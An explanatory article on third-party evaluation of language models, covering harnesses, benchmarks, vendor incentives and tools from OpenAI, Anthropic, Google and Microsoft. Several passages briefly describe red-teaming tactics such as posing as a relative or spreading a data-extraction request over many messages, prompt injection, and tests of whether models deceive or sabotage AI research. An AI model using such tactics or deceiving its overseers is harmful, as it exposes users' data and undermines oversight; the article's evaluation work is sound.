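# Third-Party Tools for Evaluating Language Models, and Why Model Vendors May Not Build Them

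## What an evaluation tool does and who makes it

An evaluation of a language model is a repeatable test consisting of a set of tasks, a way of running them and a rule for scoring the results. Vendors, the companies that develop and sell models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, routinely run evaluations. So do their customers, the organisations that use the models, usually in their own applications. But much of the testing software and many of the published scores come from startups, universities, nonprofits and government institutes that are neither vendors nor customers. Their work is usually called third-party evaluation. The tests cover quality (whether an answer serves the user) and safety (whether the model does harm).

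### A bank tests its support assistant

Suppose a bank wants to put a support assistant on its website. The assistant combines a vendor's model with the bank's instructions, its documents and a connection to its account records. Before releasing it to the public, the bank wants to know whether it answers correctly and whether it refuses to reveal account data to unauthorized people.

The bank starts by writing tasks, which are test cases with a defined input and criteria for success. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes 97 tasks for an invented bank. In one, an account holder has lost a wallet and asks the assistant to freeze a card. Given the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions, the assistant should cancel it instead. To work that out, it has to search 698 internal documents. The average task requires information from about 19 of these documents and nine or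 ten tool calls, the commands a model uses to read or change records.

Software called a harness then runs the task. It passes the account holder's message to the assistant, carries out the assistant's tool calls on a mock database and keeps the conversation going, often with a second language model in the account holder's role. It also saves the trace, the full record of prompts, replies and tool calls, which people check when a score seems odd. Finally, a scorer grades the run. The scorer can be a short program, a person, or another language model working from written criteria (a model judge). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term "grader" instead of "scorer".

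A scorer that reads only the chat would pass an assistant that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists, an example from Anthropic. Shi and colleagues check the final state of the bank's records. They also repeat each task, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An assistant that succeeds 75% of the time gets three attempts in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). In the March 2026 results, the best system passed 25.5% of the bank tasks on a single attempt, and no system passed more than 13.4% of them on all four attempts.

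The question about account data needs different tasks and a different scoring rule. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, treats inaccuracy and data leakage as separate risks. To test for leakage, the bank would write prompts that try to extract information such as a named person's phone number, and count how often the assistant reveals it. Whether a reply is a leak depends on who is asking. A bank employee may look up several clients' balances through an internal chatbot, but the same reply from a public chatbot would be a violation.

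A safety score alone can hide that an assistant is useless, because one that refuses every request has a perfect leakage rate. IMDA therefore advises also running a set of legitimate requests and counting the wrongful refusals.

Some requirements are hard to classify as quality or safety, such as the identity check an assistant should make before it touches an account. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working agents, includes a bank-support task whose score depends on the final outcome and on whether the assistant told the account holder every required fact. It reports compliance with identity verification separately, for information only, so an assistant could skip the check and keep its headline score. *CXBench* (2026) has 120 tasks, from banking and five other regulated fields, that test whether the agent followed the required process as well as whether it finished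 the job. A perfect result there would not prove that a real deployment is legal, since the benchmark covers only the requirements written into it. For the bank, the identity check belongs with safety, because skipping it can harm someone else.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. IMDA likens it to an exam with an answer key. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. A benchmark covers only what its designers thought of. Red teaming fills some of that gap. Testers try to make the system misbehave, and change tactics as they go. When testing the bank's assistant, they might pose as a worried relative or spread a request for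 someone's address over ten innocent-looking messages.

Rare failures show why a bank would want both. Suppose the assistant leaks data once in every 10,000 conversations. Catching such a failure with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA suggests. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no leak is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The higher number strengthens IMDA's practical point that sending large numbers of prompts blindly is a poor way to find rare failures, and that somebody should go looking for them.

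### Software, rankings and assessments

People use "third-party evaluation" for at least three different things, and a bank that buys one while expecting another will be disappointed.

One kind of evaluation tool is software that the customer runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free example. A bank, for instance, supplies the tasks and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, then saves the results in a folder on the bank's machine. The institute wrote the tool, but the bank does the testing, and bad tasks will give it bad results. A bank that lacks the staff can hire a firm to do the work. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes one such pairing from a Singapore pilot, in which Standard Chartered worked with PwC on an assistant for relationship managers' emails to clients.

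Testing firms also run one benchmark on many models and publish rankings of the scores. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* does this with the invented bank described above, whose tasks come from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. At the start of December 2026 the leader was Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). That is about double the best score in March. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from between those dates, put GPT-5.5 first with 37.4%. Models have clearly improved, though Sierra also changed the search tools available to them after the launch, so some of the rise may come from the set-up. With 97 tasks, one task changes a score by about a percentage point, so a bank can learn almost nothing from the order of the top three.

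Artificial Analysis also maintains private benchmarks, such as AA-Briefcase, which covers long office projects. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may score higher than it would on new ones, and NAAIMES recommends withholding questions or answers to reduce that risk. However, outsiders cannot check withheld questions for mistakes. Rankings from both public and private benchmarks describe how models handle the testing firm's tasks, so the bank will have to test for itself how models handle its own rules and documents.

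The remaining kind is an assessment by an organisation that studies the vendor's model, such as the research nonprofit METR. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR partnered with the vendor on twelve of them. The other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts model access and free usage from vendors.

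METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the evidence for its risk assessments: real-world impacts, tests of the most advanced models' capabilities, extrapolation, and information that METR requests from the companies. A bank could not easily get that information from the companies. Some outside evaluators also work inside the vendor for a time, as embedded evaluators. These evaluators judge whether a model could contribute to very serious harm, so their findings won't show the bank whether its assistant cancels the right card.

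### Who needs the result, and for what

NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before anything else, because the purpose affects which tasks they choose, how they score them and what they report. Developers, deployers and third-party evaluators share many of the same techniques, and NIST, the US standards agency, addressed its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to all three. But these groups need different things from a result.

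A vendor uses evaluations to improve a model during development. When Anthropic added web search to its Claude app, the team wanted the model to search for the weather but to answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. The team wrote tests for both cases and revised the prompts and the tests many times. The scores had to be quick to produce and point to something fixable, but nobody outside had to believe them. Large benchmarks often don't show what to fix. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes developers of coding agents who watch an overall score move by a few points and have no idea why. It favours tests of specific behaviours.

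A customer uses evaluations to build an application. The bank needs to know whether its assistant, with its particular documents and rules, is good enough to launch, and whether it still will be after a switch to a newer model. According to Anthropic, teams with their own tests can switch in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. Public benchmarks are of limited help. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on the Singapore pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. Participants mostly used test data specific to their own application, and rarely used off-the-shelf test sets except to check public-facing applications for harmful content.

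A team can start with a small test set. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. A set that small will show that last week's change broke card cancellations, but it has almost no chance of catching a leak that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

Finally, regulators, the public and prospective customers want assurance that a model is safe, and they have to rely on results they did not produce. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected to the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A vendor's own result may be accurate, but readers have no good way of telling, so the evaluator's independence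 and access matter far more for this purpose than in development.

A result that is useful for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another. NAAIMES warns evaluators never to adjust prompts or settings on the same items they use for the final score, and calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A vendor that has spent months improving a model against a set of tasks has done much the same thing on a larger scale. The tasks were useful for development, but because the vendor improved the model against them, the final score is weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

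In December 2025 Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, announced a first group of firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, that would test AI with help from the regulator and Advai, a specialist testing company. Their planned uses included customer service and complaint handling, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks*. A second group, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began testing with members of the public in April 2026, and an assessment report is due in the first quarter of 2027 (Retail Banker International, 2026). The banks get help with their applications and the regulator sees how those applications behave, but neither the banks nor the regulator learns much about how the same vendor's model would behave when other companies use it.

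### Where the tools came from

Researchers built the first widely shared harnesses to compare models on equal terms. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, released its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in 2022. Early versions mostly gave a model one prompt and scored one answer. That was the normal way to test a model at the time, but it is now outdated, at least for testing assistants that hold long conversations and change records.

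In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, many companies began building applications on language models and found that a new prompt that fixed one reply would break another. LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize's Phoenix all appeared that year, and developers used such tools to record traces and score outputs in one place. The products still exist, but what they do has changed a lot since then.

Governments began releasing evaluation tools a little later. On 10 May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, released Inspect under an open-source licence. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) called it the first safety-testing platform led by a state-backed body to go into wider use, and named startups, academics, AI developers and other governments as its intended users. Later in 2024 the institute and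 two partners added Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made benchmarks, because separate organisations kept writing their own versions of the same tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reported that Inspect had more than 50 contributors by then, including some of the vendors whose models it tests.

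## Why a model vendor may leave evaluation tools to others

A vendor has the model, skilled engineers and a great deal of usage data, so it could build most of the evaluation software its customers need. There are six reasons, mostly economic, why it may still leave much of this work to others. The strength of each reason depends on whether the evaluation is used to develop a model, build a customer's application or give outsiders assurance.

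When GPT-4 was the leading model, Eric Ho, a co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, published a list of ideas for AI safety businesses, including testing software, red teaming as a service and audits. Ho reported a "substantial appetite" among the leading labs for outside red teaming, and thought the market was small but that each customer might pay a lot. Evaluation businesses would also have to compete with nonprofits that work for free. For software that keeps AI agents within set limits, Ho saw OpenAI as a serious competitor, and thought an outsider's advantage might be a product that works with every vendor's models. The post contains early versions of the arguments about low revenue and neutrality, but Ho did not predict that vendors would leave such tools to others.

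### Buyers discount a seller's test of its own product

Vendors gain from good scores, and buyers usually cannot check them. If a vendor tells a bank that its model leaks data once in 10,000 conversations, the bank does not know whether the vendor ran one test or ran five and published the best result. The bank will trust that figure less than the same figure from a tester with no stake in the result. If buyers give little weight to a vendor's own tests, good results add few sales, and the vendor may do better to let an outsider run the tests.

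*Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a comment from the engineering association IEEE that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". NTIA wanted both self-assessment and independent evaluation, and thought self-assessment alone unlikely to be enough. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* goes further, comparing AI vendors to nineteenth-century meatpackers and to Boeing, whose employees acted as representatives of the US aviation regulator before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Forum AI is in the evaluation business and picked industries in which self-regulation had failed, so its examples show that the danger is real but not how common it is.

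### Why a good vendor might publish its scores anyway

A well-known result in economics suggests the opposite. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers of good products should voluntarily reveal product quality, even to buyers who do not trust them.

Suppose three vendors sell models that are worth $90, $60 and $30 a month to a customer. Each vendor knows what its own model is worth and can prove it for free. The customer knows the three values but not which model is which.

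- If nobody publishes anything, the customer will pay the average, $60, for any of the models. The vendor of the $90 model can do better, so it publishes its result.
- The two silent models are now worth $45 on average. The vendor of the $60 model can do better than that, so it publishes too.
- Only one vendor is still silent, and the customer can work out that its model is the $30 one.

Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for language models, vendors with good models would be eager to build convincing tests. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, and several are doubtful here. Quality has to lie on a single scale, whereas a model can be good at contracts and bad at card cancellations. Sellers also have to know their own quality, disclosure has to be free, and buyers have to draw the right conclusion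 from a seller's silence.

A seller's silence is hard to interpret when some sellers have nothing to disclose, a point that Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace to a 1985 paper by Dye. Suppose a larger market has equal numbers of $90, $60 and $30 models, and only half the vendors of each kind have a usable test result. Customers cannot tell whether a silent vendor has no result or is hiding one. Vendors with a result of $90 or $60 still publish it, while those with a result of $30 keep quiet. Of the models without a published result, three quarters are untested and worth $60 on average, and a quarter are $30 models whose vendors are hiding the result. These models are therefore worth $52.50 on average, so a silent vendor gets $52.50 for a $30 model.

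The problem gets worse when the seller also chooses the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes a seller who does not yet know the product's quality, picks a test in private, and may hide the result. Buyers learn which test was used only if the seller publishes the result. Suppose a vendor can choose between a hard test that only models worth $90 pass and an easy test that models worth $60 also pass, and that each test gives a usable result half the time.

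If customers expect vendors to use the hard test, they will pay $54 for a model with no advertised pass, and a vendor that uses the hard test takes in $60 on average. A vendor that quietly switches to the easy test can advertise a pass worth $75 (the average of $90 and $60) and still collects $54 when it has no pass to show, so its average rises to $61. Every vendor has the same reason to switch. Once customers expect the easy test, the price of a model with no advertised pass drops to $52.50. Vendors average $60 again, so they have gained nothing, and customers can no longer tell a $90 model from a $60 one. A vendor that went back to the hard test would average only $58.75.

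A test that reported the exact value of each model would earn the vendor the same $60, so the vendor would choose the pass/fail test if it is cheaper. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve matters by setting a minimum standard for such tests. They also find an exception: sellers with good private information may pick harder tests to set themselves apart. This matters for model vendors, who usually know a good deal about their models before any formal test.

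Buyers may not realize that a vendor has left out poor results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the original theory on 324 people. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high. Senders did come to disclose fully when players were given random roles and learned the true number after every round. A bank gets almost no such feedback, since it rarely finds out which results a vendor left out.

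In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a simulated market of AI systems, some of them bad. Participants could hand tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to a system of their choice. Showing each system's accuracy while hiding a second measure of quality helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. However, the researchers decided what to show, and a vendor would choose the measure that favored it.

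Vendors choose what to report about their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, which are documents describing a model, and suggests outside audits as one remedy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators whether they also tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it. An honest answer would fix much of the problem, but an outsider has trouble checking whether the answer is honest.

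The experiments suggest that buyers discount a vendor's tests less than they should. This weakens the argument as a prediction of what vendors will do, because a favourable test is still worth producing if buyers partly believe it.

### A vendor cannot credibly rank its rivals

A bank choosing a model wants to see several models do the same tasks. A vendor that publishes such a comparison picks the tasks, the settings and the competing models, and each choice can change the ranking. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one particular furnace has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer doesn't know what other charts the salesman could have brought. The vendor may also gain little from publishing, because few people will be impressed if its own model comes first, and if it comes third, the vendor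 has spent money promoting two competitors.

Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, says in *Vals AI Independent Evaluation Lab* that the testing company Vals AI competes on neutrality. Its customers can compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without relying on one of those vendors to score them. Neutrality can also matter to developers when a tool produces no public ranking. After OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the testing startup Promptfoo, the developer Rashed objected in *Why I built a neutral LLM eval framework after Promptfoo joined OpenAI* that vendors increasingly own the tools for testing their own products, and released a free alternative. This is one developer's reaction and doesn't show that customers left Promptfoo.

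Outsiders are not automatically neutral, though. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies with private test sets may have business relationships with the vendors whose models they score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates the market for evaluations, asks whether the vendors that submit most aggressively gain at consumers' expense when ranking sites earn money from submissions.

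A vendor can also avoid the conflict of interest in ranking its own models by selling a tool and leaving the ranking to the customer. If the customer writes the tasks, runs them on its own computers and can read the tool's code, the vendor has few ways to bias the result. It has more if the tool includes a model that grades the answers, especially one from the vendor's own model family.

### Evaluation earns little beside models

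Running tests for other companies is a small business compared with selling models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites PitchBook data that valued Promptfoo at $86 million after a July 2025 funding round. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives a valuation of about $119 million, also from PitchBook. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026; The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $86 million in 19 hours and $119 million in 26 hours.

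The comparison is rough. Startups are often valued at many times their yearly revenue, so comparing revenue with revenue would probably widen the gap. Comparing the same dates would narrow it, because OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, $86 million was a little over two days' revenue. Either way, a manager with ten good engineers would find it hard to justify putting them on a product of that size. If the same engineers could raise model revenue by 1%, they would bring in an extra $100 million a quarter.

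But the same calculation can also favour building the tool. Suppose good testing software made customers confident enough to put more of their work on OpenAI's models, and they spent 1% more as a result. That would also be $100 million a quarter, more than Promptfoo's entire reported value in July 2025, so the tool could pay for itself even if it were free. When OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase, it seemed to present automated security testing as a feature that helps to sell another product. It said the testing would become a native part of Frontier, its platform for AI agents, because companies need to test agents and keep records before they rely on them.

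No published evidence shows that testing tools raise model sales by 1% or any other amount. Extra revenue would not necessarily mean extra profit either, since Dina reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI in the same quarter. Still, low revenue from evaluation is a reason not to start an evaluation business, and a model vendor can offer evaluation tools without starting one.

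The market may also grow. Ho guessed, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, that companies would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. At 5%, customers who spend $10 billion a quarter on AI would spend $500 million of it on risk and compliance products, a much broader category than evaluation tools.

### Good tests need the customer's data and expertise

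To write the invented bank's lost-wallet test, a vendor would have needed the bank's documents and somebody who understood them. It would need different documents and specialists for each new customer, such as a law firm or a hospital, but those customers already have both.

Sacra's *Embedded Eval Platforms Replace Leaderboards* describes how customers use tools such as LangSmith to turn their own prompts, traces and review queues into tests. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* argues that the biggest threat to evaluation companies may come from their customers, who are making evaluation part of the product. *Why eval startups fail* (2025) similarly says that customers who train models further are already writing their own tests.

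These observations are plausible, but they apply to outside evaluation companies at least as much as to vendors, since neither has the bank's documents. They also concern the content of the tests, not the software that stores tasks, runs them and displays traces. That software can be much the same for a bank and a hospital, and a vendor can supply it without any tasks. However, Ho wondered whether any single product could handle the wide variety of settings in which companies would use AI agents. If none can, customers will have to build more of the software themselves, whether they buy from a vendor or an outside company.

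### Easy comparison helps customers leave

A test set that helps a bank upgrade quickly to its vendor's newer model works just as well on a rival vendor's model. A vendor that helps the bank write a good test set therefore also makes it easier for the bank to leave, or to threaten to leave when the contract comes up for renewal.

Better information can also lower prices across the market. If two vendors' models run on different cloud services, customers who can't judge which model is more accurate stay with the cloud they already use. Once they have reliable scores, more of them are willing to move for a better model or a discount, and both vendors have to cut prices. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that this effect can keep firms, including the one with the better product, from disclosing quality even when disclosure costs nothing. This happens only with certain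 mixes of customer preferences, and nobody seems to have measured whether the market for language models has such a mix.

Withholding a tool does a vendor little good, though, if customers can get another one for free. The bank can already download Inspect and run it on models from several vendors. A vendor that offers nothing loses whatever influence it would have had over the bank's testing, and the bank can still leave. Smaller vendors benefit from easy comparison because it brings them customers from the market leader. Even the leader wants its customers to move quickly to its newer models, and they need tests for that as well. If a vendor wants to keep customers from switching, we should expect it to offer a tool that works best with its own models and makes it awkward to take the tests elsewhere.

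### A documented failure can create obligations

Once a vendor has a written record that its model helps with a dangerous task, a court, regulator or journalist can ask what the vendor did about it. A vendor that never ran the test has no such record. Dranove and Jin describe a similar theoretical result, in which sellers who must publish whatever they find may choose to find out less if finding out is costly. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.

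Software companies have made the same point about themselves. Their trade group, BSA, warned in a comment cited by NTIA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would lead to "less thorough examinations". BSA's members would have had to publish those assessments, so the warning was in their interest, but it fits the theory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for embedded evaluators. Vendors may be more willing to let in evaluators who publish nothing, but then there is no public pressure on them to fix what the evaluators find.

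Model vendors face more legal risk in the European Union than they used to. According to LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework*, since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own technical evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. LayerLens sells evaluations, so it benefits when vendors worry about these powers.

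These powers make it less useful for a vendor not to know about a failure, because a regulator that can run its own tests may find it anyway. A vendor that tested carefully can show that it took care, and Forum AI argues that outside certification lowers legal liability for this reason. Fear of liability is a reason to test less or to keep the results confidential, but it is little reason to prefer somebody else's tools, because the vendor also has a record of any failure that an outside evaluator reports to it.

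### The case for building in-house

Vendors need evaluations to build their models. During training, engineers repeatedly have to decide whether a change made the model better, and they can't send every intermediate version to an outside firm and wait for a report. They may not want outsiders to see those versions either. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software tracks training runs, and said that training depends on seeing "how a model evolves in real time" (OpenAI, 2025). The purchase shows that OpenAI was willing to buy a measurement tool it already used, but it is weak evidence about tests of finished models, since Neptune's software is for training.

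Vendors also have data that outsiders lack. Sacra's *Labs Internalizing Evaluation Processes* points out that vendors can score models against real customer traces, failed tool calls and safety incidents that the public ranking site Arena does not have. Suppose a new model starts sending dates in the wrong format to booking systems. Each customer sees a few failures, while the vendor may see thousands and can turn them into a test the same day. However, the vendor can read only what customers' contracts allow, and it usually cannot check customers' own records.

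A vendor that bundles evaluation with its platform also has a sales advantage. A bank, for example, has to approve every company that will receive its account holders' messages, which can mean a security review, a contract and a decision about where the data may go. The bank has already approved its model vendor. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals* argues that buyers may therefore choose the vendor's evaluation feature over another company's better benchmark. This is an analyst's judgement, and Sacra offers no sales figures to support it. Sacra also notes that regulated customers like software they can host themselves because it avoids the same review.

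Finally, vendors have had more practice. In March 2024 NTIA judged that internal evaluations were "more mature and robust" than independent ones, and that internal teams benefit from their access to relevant material. The judgement is old by now, but the advantage in access persists because the vendor decides who else can use that material.

### How the arguments fare for each use

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each argument should discourage a vendor from building its own tools.

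| Argument | Developing a model | A customer's application | Outside assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers discount the seller's test | Weak: no buyer has to believe the score | Weak if the customer writes and runs the tests | Strong |
| A vendor cannot rank rivals | Weak: engineers want an honest private comparison | Moderate, especially if the vendor supplies the judge | Strong |
| Evaluation earns little | Weak: the return is a better model | Moderate: the tool may help to sell models | Moderate: the return is trust, which is hard to price |
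| Tests need the customer's data | Moderate: the vendor must hire experts in some fields | Strong for the tests, weak for the software | Weak for dangers that do not depend on one application |
| Comparison helps customers leave | Weak: customers never see these tests | Moderate: free tools already exist | Weak: outsiders publish rankings anyway |
| Failures create obligations | Moderate: authorities may demand internal records | Weak: the customer often holds the record | Moderate: a reason for secrecy more than for outsiders |

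The arguments for leaving evaluation to others are all weak for the testing a vendor does while developing a model, and a vendor that didn't do this testing itself could hardly train a competitive model. It may still hire outsiders for particular jobs such as red teaming, as Ho reported. For customers' applications, the arguments mostly support leaving the tests to the customer, but they aren't good reasons for the vendor not to build the software for running them.

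A vendor's own tools are least useful for outside assurance, because the result has to convince people who have reason to doubt the vendor. Handing the job to a private certifier does not guarantee openness either. Asseyer and Weksler show that a profit-seeking certifier may earn most by offering a precise certificate at a price that only some sellers will pay. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller without a certificate failed or never applied. They give the example of credit ratings, which are precise but cover only about half of US municipal bonds. Energy Star, a much cruder label designed by a government agency, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market.

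## What vendors have built, bought and hired

If the economic arguments are right, vendors should do their own testing during development, perhaps give customers software for running tests, and bring in outsiders when other people need to trust the result. The record up to December 2026 mostly fits, but vendors have split over customers' tools. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to close the evaluation tools on their developer platforms, while Google and Microsoft were expanding theirs.

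### OpenAI and Anthropic give up their hosted tools

OpenAI's Evals platform ran a customer's test cases on a model and checked the outputs against the customer's own criteria for style and content. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* lists Google and Anthropic among the providers whose models Evals could test, and a customer could also connect a model of its own. OpenAI paid for the outside vendors' answers, up to a monthly limit of $5 to $200 that depended on the customer's usage tier. But tests of outside models could not include tool calls. The bank could have used Evals to compare how two vendors' models explain an overdraft fee, but not to check whether a rival's model cancels the right card, because cancelling a card takes a tool call. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, Evals worked best with OpenAI's own models, as a vendor worried about losing customers would want.

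On June 3, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was ending the product. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled existing tests to become read-only on October 31 and the product to shut down on November 30. OpenAI (2026) recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, the open-source testing tool whose maker it had agreed to buy in March. Customers have to rebuild their tests by hand and should check any rebuilt model judge before relying on it. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide apparently described a button for exporting a ready-to-run Promptfoo test, since a forum user, cboisen, asked in *Deprecation notice* where to find it. Replies pointed to an export menu, but cboisen expected that to produce a file of past results, which isn't enough to run a test again.

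Anthropic had a simpler tool, which its *Evaluate prompts in the developer console* (2024) introduced as a way to generate test cases for a prompt and compare Claude's outputs. The tool was part of the Workbench, a page where developers tried out prompts. Access to the Workbench ended on August 17, 2026, and saved tests did not carry over, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *How do I use the playground?* explains that developers can run a prompt in the replacement but cannot evaluate one. In October, Anthropic began beta testing a feature that helps customers use other companies' tools by sending traces to whatever monitoring software they already have.

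Neither company's notice gives a reason. The closures fit the argument that evaluation earns little compared with models. They fit less well with the idea that vendors use evaluation tools to stop customers from leaving. A vendor with that aim would have kept customers' tests in its own dashboard, but OpenAI directed customers to a tool that stores tests in a file alongside their code and also runs on rivals' models.

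In October 2025 Anthropic also released Petri, free software for testing models themselves. One model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Petri works with any vendor's model. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that others will see the results as "neutral and credible".

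Anthropic's handover of Petri is the clearest case of a vendor acting on the argument that buyers give less weight to a seller's own tests. The handover makes the software more independent, but it does much less to make Anthropic's own Petri results independent, because Anthropic still runs those tests on Claude and decides how to report them.

### Google and Microsoft expand theirs

Google made its evaluation service for models and agents generally available on July 31, 2026. It has more than 20 ready-made metrics. Some use a fixed formula to compare an output with a reference answer. Others use a model to judge, for instance, whether an agent reached the user's goal, called the right tools or revealed personal information. The service can also generate test cases, simulate the user in a long conversation, and intercept tool calls to return errors. The bank could use these simulated errors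 to find out what its assistant tells people when the card system is down. After launch, the bank could use the same metrics to grade a sample of live conversations.

Google recommends a method called adaptive rubrics, in which a model writes pass-or-fail checks for each prompt and the service grades the response against them. In Google Cloud's example, the prompt asks for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article about renewable energy. The checks are that the response summarises the article, has four sentences and keeps an optimistic tone. The sample response fails the tone check because its last sentence mentions problems with the power grid, so it scores 66.7%. An editor might well have accepted that sentence, so a customer who uses this method should read some of the checks and verdicts before trusting the average.

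Customers who write code can test any model available through LiteLLM, a library that connects to many vendors' models. In the web console, they can generate responses only from Google's Gemini models, so a manager at the bank would need an engineer to run the full comparison.

Google charges nothing extra for code-based and formula-based checks, but customers pay standard rates for the model calls that the judges make. Google therefore earns revenue from evaluation through additional sales of its existing model services.

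Microsoft made evaluations in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, generally available on March 16, 2026. *Generally Available* (skohlmeier, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes built-in tests for the relevance and coherence of answers, compliance with safety policies, and groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support the answer. A separate retrieval test checks whether the search found the right documents. If the bank's assistant quotes the wrong fee, the groundedness and retrieval tests together show whether it ignored the right document or never received it. Tests that customers write themselves were still in preview at launch.

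For safety testing, Microsoft offers an AI Red Teaming Agent, which automatically attacks a model or an application and grades the responses. It was in public preview in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's Foundry also sells rivals' models. In April 2026 Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, along with models of its own, and began offering batch evaluations for third-party agents.

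Google and Microsoft run cloud services that sell other vendors' models, so they probably have less to lose than OpenAI and Anthropic when customers compare models. If a test persuades the bank to switch from Gemini to Claude, Google can still sell the bank Claude. This difference would explain why the two vendors that mainly sell their own models are the ones that closed their tools. But four companies are too few to establish this, and Google and Microsoft also had large businesses in developer tools long before language models.

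### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Ian Webster led a team building language-model products at Discord, a chat company, and found that existing security scanners did not help with a chatbot that promised users things it had no authority to give. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies is now* recounts how Webster wrote Promptfoo at night and on weekends, then started a company with Michael D'Angelo. The company had raised about $23.4 million and grown to 23 people by March 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced plans to buy it for an undisclosed price.

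Promptfoo runs ordinary tests of an application's answers. It also simulates a hostile user attacking the application, records what works and refines the attack. OpenAI planned to build these tests into its agent platform, Frontier, which was then a month old. Companies would be able to test their agents for data leaks, misuse of tools and prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. OpenAI also promised reports to help customers document their testing and follow changes over time.

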